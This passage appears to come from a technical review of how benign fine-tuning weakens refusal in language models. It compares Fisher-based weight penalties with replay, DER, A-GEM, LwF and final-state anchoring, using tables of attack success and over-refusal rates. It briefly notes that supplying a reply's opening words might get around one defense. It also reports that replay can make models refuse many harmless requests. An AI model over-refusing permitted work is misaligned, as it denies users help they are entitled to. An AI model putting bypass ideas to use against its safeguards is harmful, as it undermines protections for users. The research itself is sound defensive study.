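Where refusal is stored may also matter during benign training. In *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models extra safety training before teaching them GSM8K word problems. They trained only the rows and columns of the weight matrices that mattered for harmful requests but not for general skills, and did not freeze those weights afterwards. After the GSM8K training, Llama-2-7B-chat's harmful score was 26 with the extra safety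 training and 41 without it, while Mistral-7B-Instruct's was 41 with it and 79 without. Some of this improvement may come from the extra safety training itself, regardless of which weights it changed.

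## Why an importance map can go out of date during training

Most importance-weighted methods score the weights once, before fine-tuning, and use the same scores throughout. Das and colleagues compute the Fisher matrix for AlignGuard-LoRA at the beginning of training or reuse one from an earlier run. Hossain and colleagues find their safety directions in the original guard model and keep them fixed. The method in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) also uses a single calculation on the original model to remove the part of every update that would change the layers' outputs on harmful prompts. But scores computed at the starting weights describe the model only at that point, and fine-tuning changes those weights.

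### Why a random update should do little harm

One argument suggests that this hardly matters. Suppose a model has n weights, and refusal is sensitive to movement in only d independent directions. A random update of length 1 has n components whose squares add up to 1. It favors no direction, so each square averages 1/n, and the d sensitive ones together average d/n. With 8 billion weights and 1,000 sensitive directions, d/n is one in eight million. If those directions were all equally sensitive, then by the quadratic damage formula a random update would do about one eight-millionth as much damage as an equally long update entirely within them.

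Springer, Lee and colleagues prove a version of this result in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* but argue that it doesn't apply to fine-tuning. If it did, benign training would almost never weaken refusal. Fine-tuning updates aren't random, because they follow the gradient of a particular task. If that gradient points partly along the sensitive directions from the start, that explains the damage. Springer and colleagues are more interested in the case where it doesn't, because they think training can later turn the updates toward those directions.

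### How training can turn toward sensitive directions

Let g be the gradient of the new task's loss at the starting weights and H its Hessian, the table of second derivatives. In an idealized version of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the weights start moving with velocity −g. As they move, the gradient changes, and this adds an acceleration of Hg. Near the start, the path is therefore

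θ(t) − θ∗ = −t g + (t²/2) H g + terms of order t³

where t is training time. Even if g has no part in the sensitive directions, Hg may have one.

Let F be the Fisher matrix for the safe behavior and P the projection onto its d most sensitive directions. What Springer and colleagues call the Alignment Instability Condition has three parts:

- Low-rank sensitivity: each of the d directions has a Fisher value of at least λ, and the values of all the others add up to at most a small number ε.
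- Initial orthogonality: the first gradient barely touches the sensitive directions, so ‖Pg‖ ≤ ε.
- Curvature coupling: the acceleration does enter them, so ‖F^½ P H g‖ ≥ γ for some positive γ.

Under these conditions, the term in t adds almost no movement in the sensitive directions. The term in t² adds at least γt²/2, with each direction weighted by the square root of its Fisher value. Damage is half the square of this weighted movement, or at least γ²t⁴/8. Doubling the training time therefore multiplies the movement by 4 and the damage by 16. Springer and colleagues propose that this explains why refusal can seem stable for a while and then collapse.

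A model with two weights shows the mechanism. Both weights start at 0, refusal depends only on weight 2, with a Fisher value of 8, and the new task's loss is

½(θ₁ − 1)² + ½θ₂² + ½θ₁θ₂

At the start, the gradient is −1 for weight 1 and zero for weight 2, so training moves only weight 1. Once θ₁ is positive, the last term means that lowering θ₂ also reduces the loss, so training moves weight 2 as well. The table compares the t⁴ formula with the damage along the exact path.

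| Training time | Weight 2 | Damage by the t⁴ formula | Actual damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.002 | 0.000025 | 0.000022 |
| 0.2 | −0.009 | 0.0004 | 0.0003 |
| 1 | −0.135 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| 2 | −0.315 | 4 | 0.40 |

Increasing t from 0.1 to 0.2 multiplies the actual damage by 14, close to the predicted 16, but increasing it from 1 to 2 multiplies the damage by only 5.5. However long training continues, the damage never exceeds 1.78. The t⁴ law describes only the beginning of training, so it cannot predict the state of a model after thousands of steps.

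### What the theorem leaves open

The full bound on movement is γt²/2 minus a term proportional to εt and another of order t³. It therefore gives no information until t is large enough for γt²/2 to exceed the εt term, and it stops being useful once the t³ term becomes large. The derivation assumes that the model starts out matching the desired behavior exactly, though an appendix replaces this with a weaker condition. It also assumes plain gradient descent, while most developers use Adam.

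The step from movement to damage also has a gap. The proof subtracts an error of order t³ from a term in t⁴, but near the start t³ is larger than t⁴, ten times larger at t = 0.1. The lower bound could therefore be negative unless something makes the error unusually small. The argument might be repairable, since the example above behaves as predicted, but the t⁴ result is better treated as a plausible account of early training than as a guarantee.

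The importance map in the two-weight example never goes out of date. The Fisher value of weight 2 is 8 throughout, and only the direction of training changes. A single check of the first gradient fails because it misses that change. An EWC penalty using the Fisher value with λ = 1 would stop weight 2 at −0.057 and reduce the final damage from 1.78 to 0.013. A projection that removed the sensitive part of every update would keep weight 2 at exactly zero.

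Springer and colleagues say that projections protect only temporarily because training bends back into the sensitive directions. This cannot happen if the directions are fixed and every update is projected. Their objection therefore works only if the sensitive directions turn during training, so that the projection protects the wrong ones. Their main theorem holds those directions fixed. An appendix lets them turn, but it assumes a limit on how fast they do so and treats the turning as a correction that weakens the bound. Whether an importance map goes out of date still has to be measured.

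### The overlap score

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* tested two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B. For each weight matrix, the researchers computed gradients on 100 safe completions from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset. They compressed each gradient to 4,096 numbers with a random projection and built a Fisher matrix from the compressed gradients. A few directions dominated these matrices, which supports the idea that sensitivity is low-rank. However, a matrix built from 100 examples can have at most 100 nonzero directions, whatever the model's actual sensitivity.

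They then fine-tuned both models on seven datasets. For each weight change ΔW, they computed an overlap score

OS = (R ΔW)ᵀ F (R ΔW)

where R is the same random projection and ΔW is written out as one long list. Apart from the factor of ½ and the compression, this is the quadratic damage formula. Gemini-2.5-Flash rated each model's answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 to 5, with higher scores meaning more harm.

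| Training data | Qwen, all weights | Qwen, LoRA | Llama, all weights | Llama, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| 100 random Alpaca examples | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| 100 GSM8K problems | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| 100 Alpaca examples chosen to weaken safety | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
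| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Harmful requests with compliant answers | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

When all the weights were trained, the two kinds of bad advice had overlap scores similar to the openly harmful data, while the benign datasets scored much lower. The scores of the selected Alpaca examples, however, did not stand out clearly from the benign ones. With LoRA, the overlap score showed no clear relationship to harm. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA introduces new dominant directions that a Fisher matrix from the original model doesn't capture.

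The overlap score seems to have tracked the type of dataset better than it tracked the harm. Training all of Qwen's weights on word problems raised the harm rating to 3.42, close to the 3.86 from bad medical advice, even though the benign datasets had much lower overlap.

The random projection may also have distorted the score. Compressing two directions to 4,096 numbers typically changes the cosine between them by about 0.016, which could hide a real value as small as the 0.0006 reported for AsFT. This noise grows with the length of the update, so a dataset would tend to score higher just because it moved the weights further. Springer and colleagues report no comparison with distance alone. They could have avoided the compression by taking the dot product of each safe completion's gradient with ΔW and squaring it, because the average of these squares is exactly ΔWᵀFΔW.

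They also present the score as a way to assess risk in advance. It works without harmful test requests, but computing it requires the weight changes, so someone has to run the fine-tuning first.

None of this tests the turning mechanism. The score uses only the final weights, so it can't show whether the first gradient already pointed into the sensitive directions or the model turned toward them later. Springer and colleagues did not measure the initial overlap, the coupling γ or the growth of damage over time. They say the calculation for γ takes too much compute to be practical. But Hg can be approximated well without the full Hessian by comparing the gradients at two nearby points along g, so measuring γ on models of this size looks feasible.

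### Evidence that sensitivity changes

Guo and colleagues, who found compliance scores overtaking refusal scores in their work on Alpaca, also examined the Fisher information for safety directly. Safety training had made it smaller and more evenly distributed, but benign fine-tuning then concentrated it again in the MLPs of the late layers. A map made before fine-tuning would therefore give some of those weights less protection than they later needed.

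Fisher values should rise somewhat as refusals become less certain. In the earlier example with two possible opening words, the exact Fisher value is 0.0099 when the model refuses with probability 0.99 and 0.25 when it refuses half the time. A uniform increase would only make a penalty based on the old map too weak, but an increase concentrated in the late MLPs suggests that the importance ranking of the parameters changes too.

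In LoRA, the importance scores for the matrix A go out of date after one training step. Because B starts at zero, changing A has no effect on the model at first, so every entry of A has a Fisher value of exactly zero. After one step B is no longer zero, and changing A does affect the model. A penalty on the LoRA matrices that uses only the starting scores would therefore leave A unconstrained for the whole run.

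Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, tracked models during benign LoRA training. They fine-tuned a separate copy on harmful data and used its weight change as a danger direction. They then trained Qwen3-8B on 5,000 ordinary instructions and measured how far its weights moved along that direction. The movement rose quickly from 0 to 6 while a safety rating fell only from about 5 to 4. Movement then slowed, but the rating dropped below 1. Llama-2-7B-chat showed the same two phases, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct declined more evenly on one of two datasets.

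This resembles the sudden collapse that the t⁴ law is meant to explain, but the theory predicts that movement into sensitive directions speeds up, and here the movement slowed down. The comparison is loose because the danger direction is a difference between two sets of weights and may not match the sensitive directions of a Fisher matrix.

The results suggest that damage rises faster than a fixed quadratic would predict. When Wang and colleagues increased the Alpaca training set from 3,000 to 50,000 examples, the final movement along one danger direction rose from about 8 to 12, and the safety rating fell from 3.8 to −0.3. Measured from a starting rating of about 5, the drop in rating was 4.4 times as large with the bigger training set, while a quadratic would predict 2.25 times. This is only a rough check, because the rating comes from a reward model and isn't the quantity in the damage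 formula.

They also found that risk was best measured late in training. They scored training examples by whether a single update on each would move the model toward the danger direction or the safe one. When the scores came from a sensitive late checkpoint, training on the 1,000 riskiest examples produced an ASR of 71.3%. When they came from an insensitive state, training on the 1,000 examples ranked riskiest produced only 38.4%. These scores rate data instead of weights, but they depend on the same gradients.

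### A fixed map that predicted damage well

In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Batra, Karuturi and colleagues report that a fixed quadratic damage formula, using the Fisher matrix for the aligned behavior, predicted the damage to LLaMA-3-8B from 30 tasks very accurately. The predictions had an R² of 0.991 against the actual damage, where 1 would mean they accounted for all the variation between tasks and 0 that they did no better than predicting the average.

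This is strong evidence that a single map can remain useful for a whole fine-tuning run, and it counts against the idea that sensitivity usually changes too fast for a fixed map to work. It doesn't contradict the t⁴ result, which also relies on a fixed quadratic and concerns how the weight change grows with time.

The agreement probably depends on how far the tasks moved the model. A quadratic underestimates the damage from changes large enough to undo a confident refusal, so the formula could closely fit thirty tasks with modest effects and still fail for a task that destroyed refusal. A few tasks with much larger damage than the rest can also raise R² even if the formula is inaccurate for the others. The results of Wang and colleagues may come from larger changes to the model, where a quadratic is less reliable.

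### What the diagonal discards

The full Fisher matrix is too large to use as a penalty, so EWC keeps only its diagonal. Batra and colleagues report an R² of 0.887 for the diagonal approximation against the full Fisher. That R² measures how well two estimates agree, while the 0.991 measures how well predictions match actual damage, so the difference between them does not directly measure lost accuracy.

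Suppose two weights feed the same signal, so that refusal depends mostly on their sum. The Fisher matrix could have 4 for each weight on its diagonal and 3.6 in the two entries off it. The damage from moving the weights by a and b is then

½(4a² + 4b² + 7.2ab)

| Change in weight 1 | Change in weight 2 | Damage, full Fisher | Damage, diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.076 | 0.040 |
| 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.004 | 0.040 |

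Moving both weights up does 19 times as much damage as moving them in opposite directions, but the diagonal gives both changes the same penalty. That penalty is too small for the harmful change and too large for the nearly harmless one, which learning the new task might require.

The error from using only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix can grow with the number of weights. If 1,000 weights contribute equally to a single signal and all move by the same amount in the same direction, the damage estimated with the full matrix is 1,000 times the diagonal estimate, even though each change looks negligible on its own. Training could produce such coordinated shifts because every weight responds to the same loss.

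Compression experiments suggest that these interactions are substantial in real language models. In *Generalized Fisher-Weighted SVD* (2025), Llama-2-Chat predicted text worse after compression using only the diagonal parts of the Fisher approximation than after compression using the full approximation. The diagonal version still did better than an older method with one importance value per row. *Scalable Kronecker-Fisher Approximation* (2026) found interactions between layers in four models with 350 million to 7 billion weights. Compressing two strongly linked layers together did more damage than the total damage from compressing each alone. Both studies concern general language ability, so the size of the effect on refusal is unknown.

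An R² of 0.887 still means that the diagonal captures most of the differences between updates. But a penalty also steers training toward updates that the diagonal predicts will do little damage, and some of those may be coordinated shifts that do much more.

### Recomputing the scores

If the map goes out of date, a developer can measure it again. *SafeAnchor* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) tested this by training Llama-2-7B-Chat on medicine, law and programming in turn, with 5,000 examples of each. The method computes a Fisher matrix for the LoRA parameters from 500 safety examples and finds the directions that account for 90% of its total, about eight per layer. It then removes most or all of the part of each task gradient that lies along those directions. After each subject, it recomputes the directions and merges them with the old ones.

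Their safety score averages refusal, truthfulness and lack of social bias. The table shows the scores after all three subjects.

| Method | Safety score | Score on the new subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 91.4 | 38.2 |
| Ordinary LoRA | 43.6 | 62.7 |
| EWC, Fisher values recomputed for each subject | 52.1 | 59.4 |
| SafeAnchor, original directions throughout | 80.1 | 61.0 |
| SafeAnchor, directions recomputed after each subject | 85.2 | 61.4 |

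The method prevented 76% of the loss with the original directions and 87% when it recomputed them. Both versions also include a term that preserves the model's outputs on safety examples and run a short repair stage if refusal falls too far, so not all of this protection comes from the map.

The first subject shows more clearly how a fixed map performs, because the method had not yet recomputed anything and no run needed the repair stage. After about 940 steps of medical training, the safety score had fallen by 1.6 points, compared with 13.1 under ordinary LoRA. So the starting map, together with the output term, was good enough for one run of ordinary length.

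EWC's poor result shows that up-to-date scores are not enough. Guo, Wu and Yiu don't say which examples they used to compute its Fisher values. If they used the medical and legal data, the values would have been up to date but would have measured the wrong behavior.

Guo, Wu and Yiu also measured how much the safety directions turned. The average cosine between old and new directions was 0.87 to 0.91 from one stage to the next and 0.82 from start to finish, compared with 0.006 for random directions. At a cosine of 0.82, about a third of a new direction's squared length is perpendicular to the old one, so the original map would miss a substantial part of it. The true change may be larger, because these figures appear to describe the merged directions, which include the old ones by design.

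Computing the directions took about 12 minutes per subject, or 8% of the total running time, so doing it more often would be practical. But the directions were recomputed only between subjects, and nobody appears to have tested whether updating the map every hundred steps or so within a run would preserve refusal better. Updating within a run could matter when the data destroys refusal within 100 examples, because an update at the end of the run would come too late.

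Frequent updates would create another risk if the penalty also began measuring movement from the current weights. Suppose a weight has a Fisher value of 8 and moves by 0.1 ten times in the same direction. If each move is measured from the weight's latest position, the damage is 0.04 per move, or 0.4 in total. Measured from the original position, the weight has moved by 1 and the damage is 4. Resetting the reference point removes earlier damage from the penalty, so a developer who recomputes the scores should still measure movement from the original weights.

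## Weight penalties compared with replay and output matching

Protecting weights preserves a behavior indirectly. A developer can also preserve it directly, by running harmful requests through the model during fine-tuning and correcting the model when its responses start to drift. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on Llama-2-7B, treating refusal as the old task.

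They first trained the base version of the model on 5,000 harmful requests paired with refusals and 5,000 harmless requests that sound dangerous. They then fine-tuned it with LoRA on GSM8K word problems, on classifying movie reviews as positive or negative, or on Python programming. They averaged ASR over three sets of harmful requests, using Llama Guard as the judge.

### Four ways to keep refusals

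EWC adds its usual penalty, anchored at the weights after safety training. The Fisher values measure importance for the safety task, so this tests EWC with the right kind of data. But Alssum and colleagues mention only a "Fisher Information Matrix", without giving the estimator, the number of examples or λ. They also don't say whether the values cover the full weight matrices or the LoRA matrices. If they cover the LoRA matrices, one of the two would start with scores of zero.

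Dark Experience Replay (DER) stores harmful requests and refusals together with the logits z that the safe model produced for them. During fine-tuning it minimizes

loss on new data + λ × average of ‖f(x) − z‖²

where f(x) is the current model's logits. Alssum and colleagues stored 250 examples for the first two tasks and 500 for programming, which is 5% of the new data.

A-GEM (Averaged Gradient Episodic Memory) also stores refusals but uses them to correct each update. It compares the gradient on new data, g, with the gradient on stored refusals, s. If their dot product is negative, the update would make the refusals less likely, so the method replaces g with

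g − (g·s / ‖s‖²) s

If g is (1, −2) and s is (1, 1), their dot product is −1 and the corrected gradient is (1.5, −1.5), whose dot product with s is zero. Dividing every entry of s by 100 would give the same corrected gradient, so the small gradients of confident refusals don't weaken this method the way they weaken an EWC penalty. Alssum and colleagues state that the correction keeps the loss on stored refusals from rising, but this holds only for very small steps, because curvature can make a larger step raise the loss.

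Learning without Forgetting (LwF) needs no safety examples. On the new data, it penalizes changes in the model's last hidden state, the list of numbers from which the model computes the logits. A word problem should therefore produce nearly the same last hidden state as before, even as the model learns to answer it better.

### Results on harmless data

The table shows ASR and task performance after fine-tuning without harmful examples. All figures are percentages.

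| Method | Word problems: ASR | Accuracy | Reviews: ASR | Accuracy | Code: ASR | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 66.0 | 24.8 | 6.2 | 95.4 | 46.4 | 20.7 |
| EWC | 44.8 | 23.8 | 1.6 | 92.2 | 8.7 | 8.5 |
| LwF | 2.7 | 20.4 | 2.1 | 94.5 | 4.3 | 18.9 |
| A-GEM | 0.9 | 22.6 | 1.6 | 95.4 | 0.4 | 20.7 |
| DER | 0.5 | 22.0 | 0.7 | 94.4 | 0.5 | 18.9 |

EWC reduced the ASR on all three tasks, but only by a third on word problems. After training on programming, it prevented most of the damage to refusal but also most of the learning. Of the 164 test problems, the unprotected model solved 34, the DER model 31 and the EWC model 14. After training on movie reviews, there was little damage to prevent, and EWC lowered accuracy by three points.

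A better λ might have helped with word problems, where the penalty lowered accuracy by only one point. It probably would not have improved the programming result enough to match DER, because changing λ only trades learning against protection, and DER did better on both.

The Fisher values came from the safety task, so unsuitable data cannot be the main reason EWC did poorly. The experiment doesn't separate the other possible causes, which include the small gradients of confident refusals, the missing interactions between weights and the unknown λ. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern for honesty. Replay preserved far more admissions of ignorance than EWC did, even though EWC's importance scores came from suitable questions.

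One of the successful methods, Refresh Learning, did use importance scores. It replays stored refusals, and before each update it briefly raises the loss on the new task, moving weights with low Fisher values the most. Its ASR was 0.2% or less on every task, though its accuracy on reviews fell to 87.3%. Alssum and colleagues didn't test it without the Fisher step, so replay alone may account for the low ASR.

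### What happens when the data contains harmful examples

Alssum and colleagues next added harmful requests, paired with compliant answers, to the word problems. They left EWC out of these tests because of its earlier results. The table gives the ASR for each share of harmful examples.

| Method | None | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 66.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% | 84.8% |
| LwF | 2.8% | 2.7% | 55.6% | 59.9% |
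| DER | 0.5% | 2.3% | 3.5% | 4.8% |

DER stayed effective throughout, and with 10% contamination it needed only 50 stored examples to keep the ASR at 3.5%. A-GEM did worse than it had on harmless data. At the same contamination level, its ASR rose to 16.6% after word problems and 15.0% after reviews. It removes only the part of an update that conflicts with the average stored refusal, so harmful training can continue in other directions.

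One set of LwF results in the main tables may be a copy of another. The ASRs for all three tasks, and the accuracies on word problems and reviews, are identical for harmless data and for 10% contamination. Separate training runs are unlikely to agree on five figures to a tenth of a point. The 2.8% in the table above comes from a further comparison and suggests that a separate harmless run exists. If the identical figures come from the contaminated run, the reported harmless results are probably about right. If they come from the harmless run, LwF might already fail at 10% contamination, which would make the jump to 55.6% less abrupt.

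LwF can protect refusal without safety examples because word problems and harmful requests pass through many of the same weights, so holding the final states steady on word problems also limits changes on harmful requests. When the new data contains harmful requests, the penalty holds their final states close to a refusal while the loss pushes them toward compliance. With enough harmful examples, the loss may outweigh the penalty. LwF can also reduce accuracy substantially on other models. On Mistral-7B, it lowered accuracy on word problems from 49.8% to 36.6%, while DER lowered it only to 48.2%.

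### What replay does to harmless requests

Models trained with DER refused more harmless requests that sound dangerous than unprotected or LwF models did. After training with 10% contamination, the DER models refused 14.4% of these requests when the task was word problems, 8.9% when it was reviews and 16.1% when it was programming. The unprotected models refused at most 1.3%, and the LwF models at most 3.0%. Alssum and colleagues give no figure for the model before fine-tuning, so DER may have made it more cautious or just preserved caution it already had.

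Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) separated these possibilities in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*. They trained two chat models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, on programming, German summaries and science questions in turn, with 500 stored examples. One version trained on the stored answers in the ordinary way, another matched only the original model's logits as DER does, and a third did both. The table shows averages over three task orders. "Over-refusal" is the share of requests refused on OR-Bench-Hard, a difficult set of harmless requests.

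| Method | Mistral: ASR | Over-refusal | Llama: ASR | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| No protection | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Stored answers | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Stored logits | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| Both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

Matching logits kept each model's behavior close to the original, including its faults. Mistral still answered nearly half of the harmful requests, and Llama still refused most of the harmless ones. Training on stored answers made both models safer than the originals, but it also made Mistral refuse two thirds of the harmless requests. Scores on the three new tasks were similar under every method, so they did not reveal this problem.

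Changing the mix of stored examples gives some control over the trade-off between over-refusal and ASR. In two of the task orders, raising the share of harmless examples from 30% to 50% lowered Mistral's over-refusal by 11 to 15 points and raised its ASR by 1 to 6 points.

Replay also depends on having good examples, and few developers publish their original safety data. In *GR-SAP*, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) had the model write its own harmful requests and answers, which made up 10% of the fine-tuning data. Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave harmful answers 6.3% of the time with no added examples and 5.9% with its own unedited ones, averaged over five tasks. Replacing the answers that a guard model flagged as unsafe with revised ones lowered the rate to 0.6%. Most of the benefit therefore came from teaching new refusals. Adding examples from the public BeaverTails dataset instead raised the rate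 to 31.6%.

In the same study, however, raising the share of replayed safety examples from 10% to 30% increased Llama's harmful answers on one test from 0.9% to 8.1% after training on word problems. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) attributes some failures of replay to formulaic refusals, which a model learns and then loses easily. Replay is still practical enough for building real models. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes a training mix that includes some of the starting model's original post-training data and new examples written by the unmodified model.

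### Why outputs can be easier to protect than weights

Freezing one weight failed in the earlier example, where the strength of a refusal was the product of two weights, 2 and 3. A penalty on the product, such as (w₁w₂ − 6)², would discourage lowering either weight alone. It would allow the weights to change to 3 and 2, which would keep the refusal equally strong and might help with a new task. EWC would penalize this change if both weights had high scores.

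The same comparison works for a full model. Let J be the table of derivatives of the logits with respect to the weights. For a small weight change Δθ, the DER penalty on one prediction is approximately

ΔθᵀJᵀJΔθ

while the exact Fisher information gives

½ Δθᵀ Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ) J Δθ

where p is the list of token probabilities and diag(p) is the table with those probabilities on its diagonal. The factor in the middle shrinks as the model becomes more certain, which is why confident refusals get low Fisher values. Matching logits has no such factor, so the same change in the logits counts equally at any level of confidence. DER also includes interactions between weights, which EWC's diagonal discards, and it measures the current model's logits at every step, so its estimate can't go out of date.

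Lu and colleagues, who found that small weight changes can still destroy refusal, constrain the model's final hidden state. Each token's logit is the dot product of this state and a fixed vector for that token, so training can make "Sure" more likely than "Sorry" only by changing the final state, regardless of which weights it updates.

Safety Bottleneck Regularization records the original model's final state at the end of a few harmful requests. During fine-tuning, it penalizes the squared distance between the current and recorded states. It needs the requests but no written refusals. In tests on Llama-3.1-8B with four tasks and 10% harmful data, using eight requests reduced the average share of harmful answers from 70.7% to 5.7%. Average task performance was 78.2%, compared with 78.1% without protection. On the movie-review task, using one request reduced the harmful share from 67.8% to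 about 6%.

The share of harmful answers depended heavily on which layer was constrained: 76.8% for layer 2, 55.9% for layer 30 and 5.8% for layer 32, the last. Later layers could compensate for a constraint on an earlier one, much as they did when Lee and colleagues froze the lower layers.

Final-state anchoring and LwF both constrain the last hidden state, but on different inputs. With 20% and 30% contamination, Lu and colleagues' method kept the rate of harmful answers at 8.2% and 7.3%, while LwF had already collapsed. The models, tasks and judges differed, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it suggests that the choice of examples matters for output constraints too.

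It is less clear why a single request protects against so many others. Lu and colleagues found that the final states of harmful requests were an average distance of 2.5 from the anchor, compared with 6.8 for harmless ones. But the harmless examples were movie reviews, which differ from harmful questions in many ways besides harm. A harmless question about killing a computer process could lie close to the anchor, and Lu and colleagues did not test for over-refusal. The method also constrains only the state that produces the first token of a reply, so an attacker who can supply the opening words might get around it.

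Training length may also affect these comparisons. Lisa, a defense that alternates between training on safety examples and on new data while limiting how far the weights move, had an ASR of at most 6.6% in Alssum and colleagues' tests with 10% contamination. Lu and colleagues, who trained for 20 passes through the data instead of three, measured harmful answer rates of 40% to 59% with Lisa at the same contamination. DER has no comparable result for training this long.

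### Gentler training

The damage from harmless data may be partly avoidable without any safety method. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, argue that poor training settings cause much of it. They varied the learning rate, the batch size and the number of batches per update while fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on two ordinary instruction datasets, Dolly and Alpaca. They also tried weight averaging, which combines the current weights with earlier ones. Quality is a score from 1 to 10 on MT-Bench, which tests how well a model follows instructions.

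| Method | Dolly: ASR | Quality | Alpaca: ASR | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary settings | 16.0% | 4.46 | 18.5% | 4.98 |
| Uniform weight penalty | 14.4% | 3.81 | 18.5% | 4.13 |
| Replay | 4.8% | 4.30 | 9.8% | 4.97 |
| A-GEM | 0.6% | 3.81 | 2.3% | 4.16 |
| Best settings | 4.6% | 4.89 | 8.1% | 4.67 |
| Weight averaging | 2.7% | 4.33 | 3.1% | 5.38 |

Better training settings did about as well as replay and needed no safety data. Alssum and colleagues used a batch size of 5 and a learning rate of 0.00005. Kim, Kwak and colleagues found that at this learning rate, the ASR stayed high however long training lasted. Gentler settings might therefore have lowered the 66% for unprotected training and left less for EWC to prevent. The comparison is approximate because LoRA usually tolerates higher learning rates than training all the weights.

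The explanation for weight averaging is doubtful. The published formula computes a running average

average ← η × previous average + (1 − η) × current weights

with η = 0.25 for the best result. After ten steps, the original weights would make up only about a millionth of this average, so it could not hold the model near its starting point. Their program may have done something different. They also mixed the original and fine-tuned weights directly, and an equal mix apparently brought the ASR below 3% with little loss of quality.

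Even with gentler training, disguised harmful requests still often succeeded. After training on Dolly, their attack success rate was 57.5% with ordinary settings, 48.9% with the best settings and 37.3% with averaging. All the fine-tuning data was ordinary instructions, except in one test that used ten examples that train a model to be obedient. The results therefore provide little evidence about data that rewards harmful answers.

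Choosing training examples with moderate gradients could also help. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues found in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* that examples with large gradients caused more of the decline in safety, while those with moderate gradients still taught the task.

### When to protect weights

The methods differ in what a developer has to store and compute.

| Method | What it stores | Extra work during training |
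|---|---|---|
| EWC | A score and an old value for each weight | A sum over the weights |
| Replay | Requests and refusals | Training on additional examples |
| DER | Requests, refusals and their logits | Running the stored examples and comparing logits |
| A-GEM | Requests and refusals | A second gradient and a correction |
| LwF | The original model or its final states | Comparing states on the new data |
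| Final-state anchoring | A few requests and their final states | Running those requests |
| Weight averaging | A second set of weights | Averaging the two sets |

For a model with 7 billion weights, EWC's scores take about 14 gigabytes at two bytes each. The logits for 250 refusals of 100 tokens take about 1.6 gigabytes with Llama-2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Final-state anchoring stores only eight lists of 4,096 numbers and lengthened training by 7%. EWC's main practical advantage is that whoever does the fine-tuning needs only the scores, not safety examples, so a developer with private safety data could compute the scores and share those. But harmful requests are easy to write, so this advantage will seldom be enough reason to choose EWC for protecting refusal.

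Newer ways of protecting weights do much better than Alssum and colleagues' EWC. In *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, Kim, Won and colleagues (2026) froze the 10% of weights with the largest gradients on safety examples while training Llama-2-7B-Chat on word problems. Freezing these weights lowered the average ASR over plain requests and three kinds of disguised request from 20.8% without protection to 9.2%, and accuracy fell by less than a point. Mixing safety examples into the training data gave an ASR of 13.6% and lower accuracy.

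Kim, Won and colleagues then rewrote each weight matrix W as WU, where the columns of U are the main directions in the layer's inputs on safety examples. The layer still computes the same output, because they rotate its input to match. Each entry of the new matrix responds to one of those directions, so freezing it protects a combination of the original weights. This lowered the ASR further, to 6.9%, but reduced accuracy by another 1.4 points. Adding the method to replay lowered replay's ASR from 13.6% to 9.5% and slightly raised accuracy. They chose a learning rate for each method separately, so some of these differences may come from lower learning rates.

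Weight protection is therefore a reasonable choice for narrow, harmless fine-tuning, especially when the developer cannot use safety examples. It also makes sense for broad skills that a few hundred stored examples can't represent, such as the English abilities that EWC preserved during training on Lithuanian. The developer can add DER's loss to the same run to protect refusal. If the data may contain harmful examples, much stronger evidence supports DER and final-state anchoring, provided the developer also checks how many harmless requests the model refuses.
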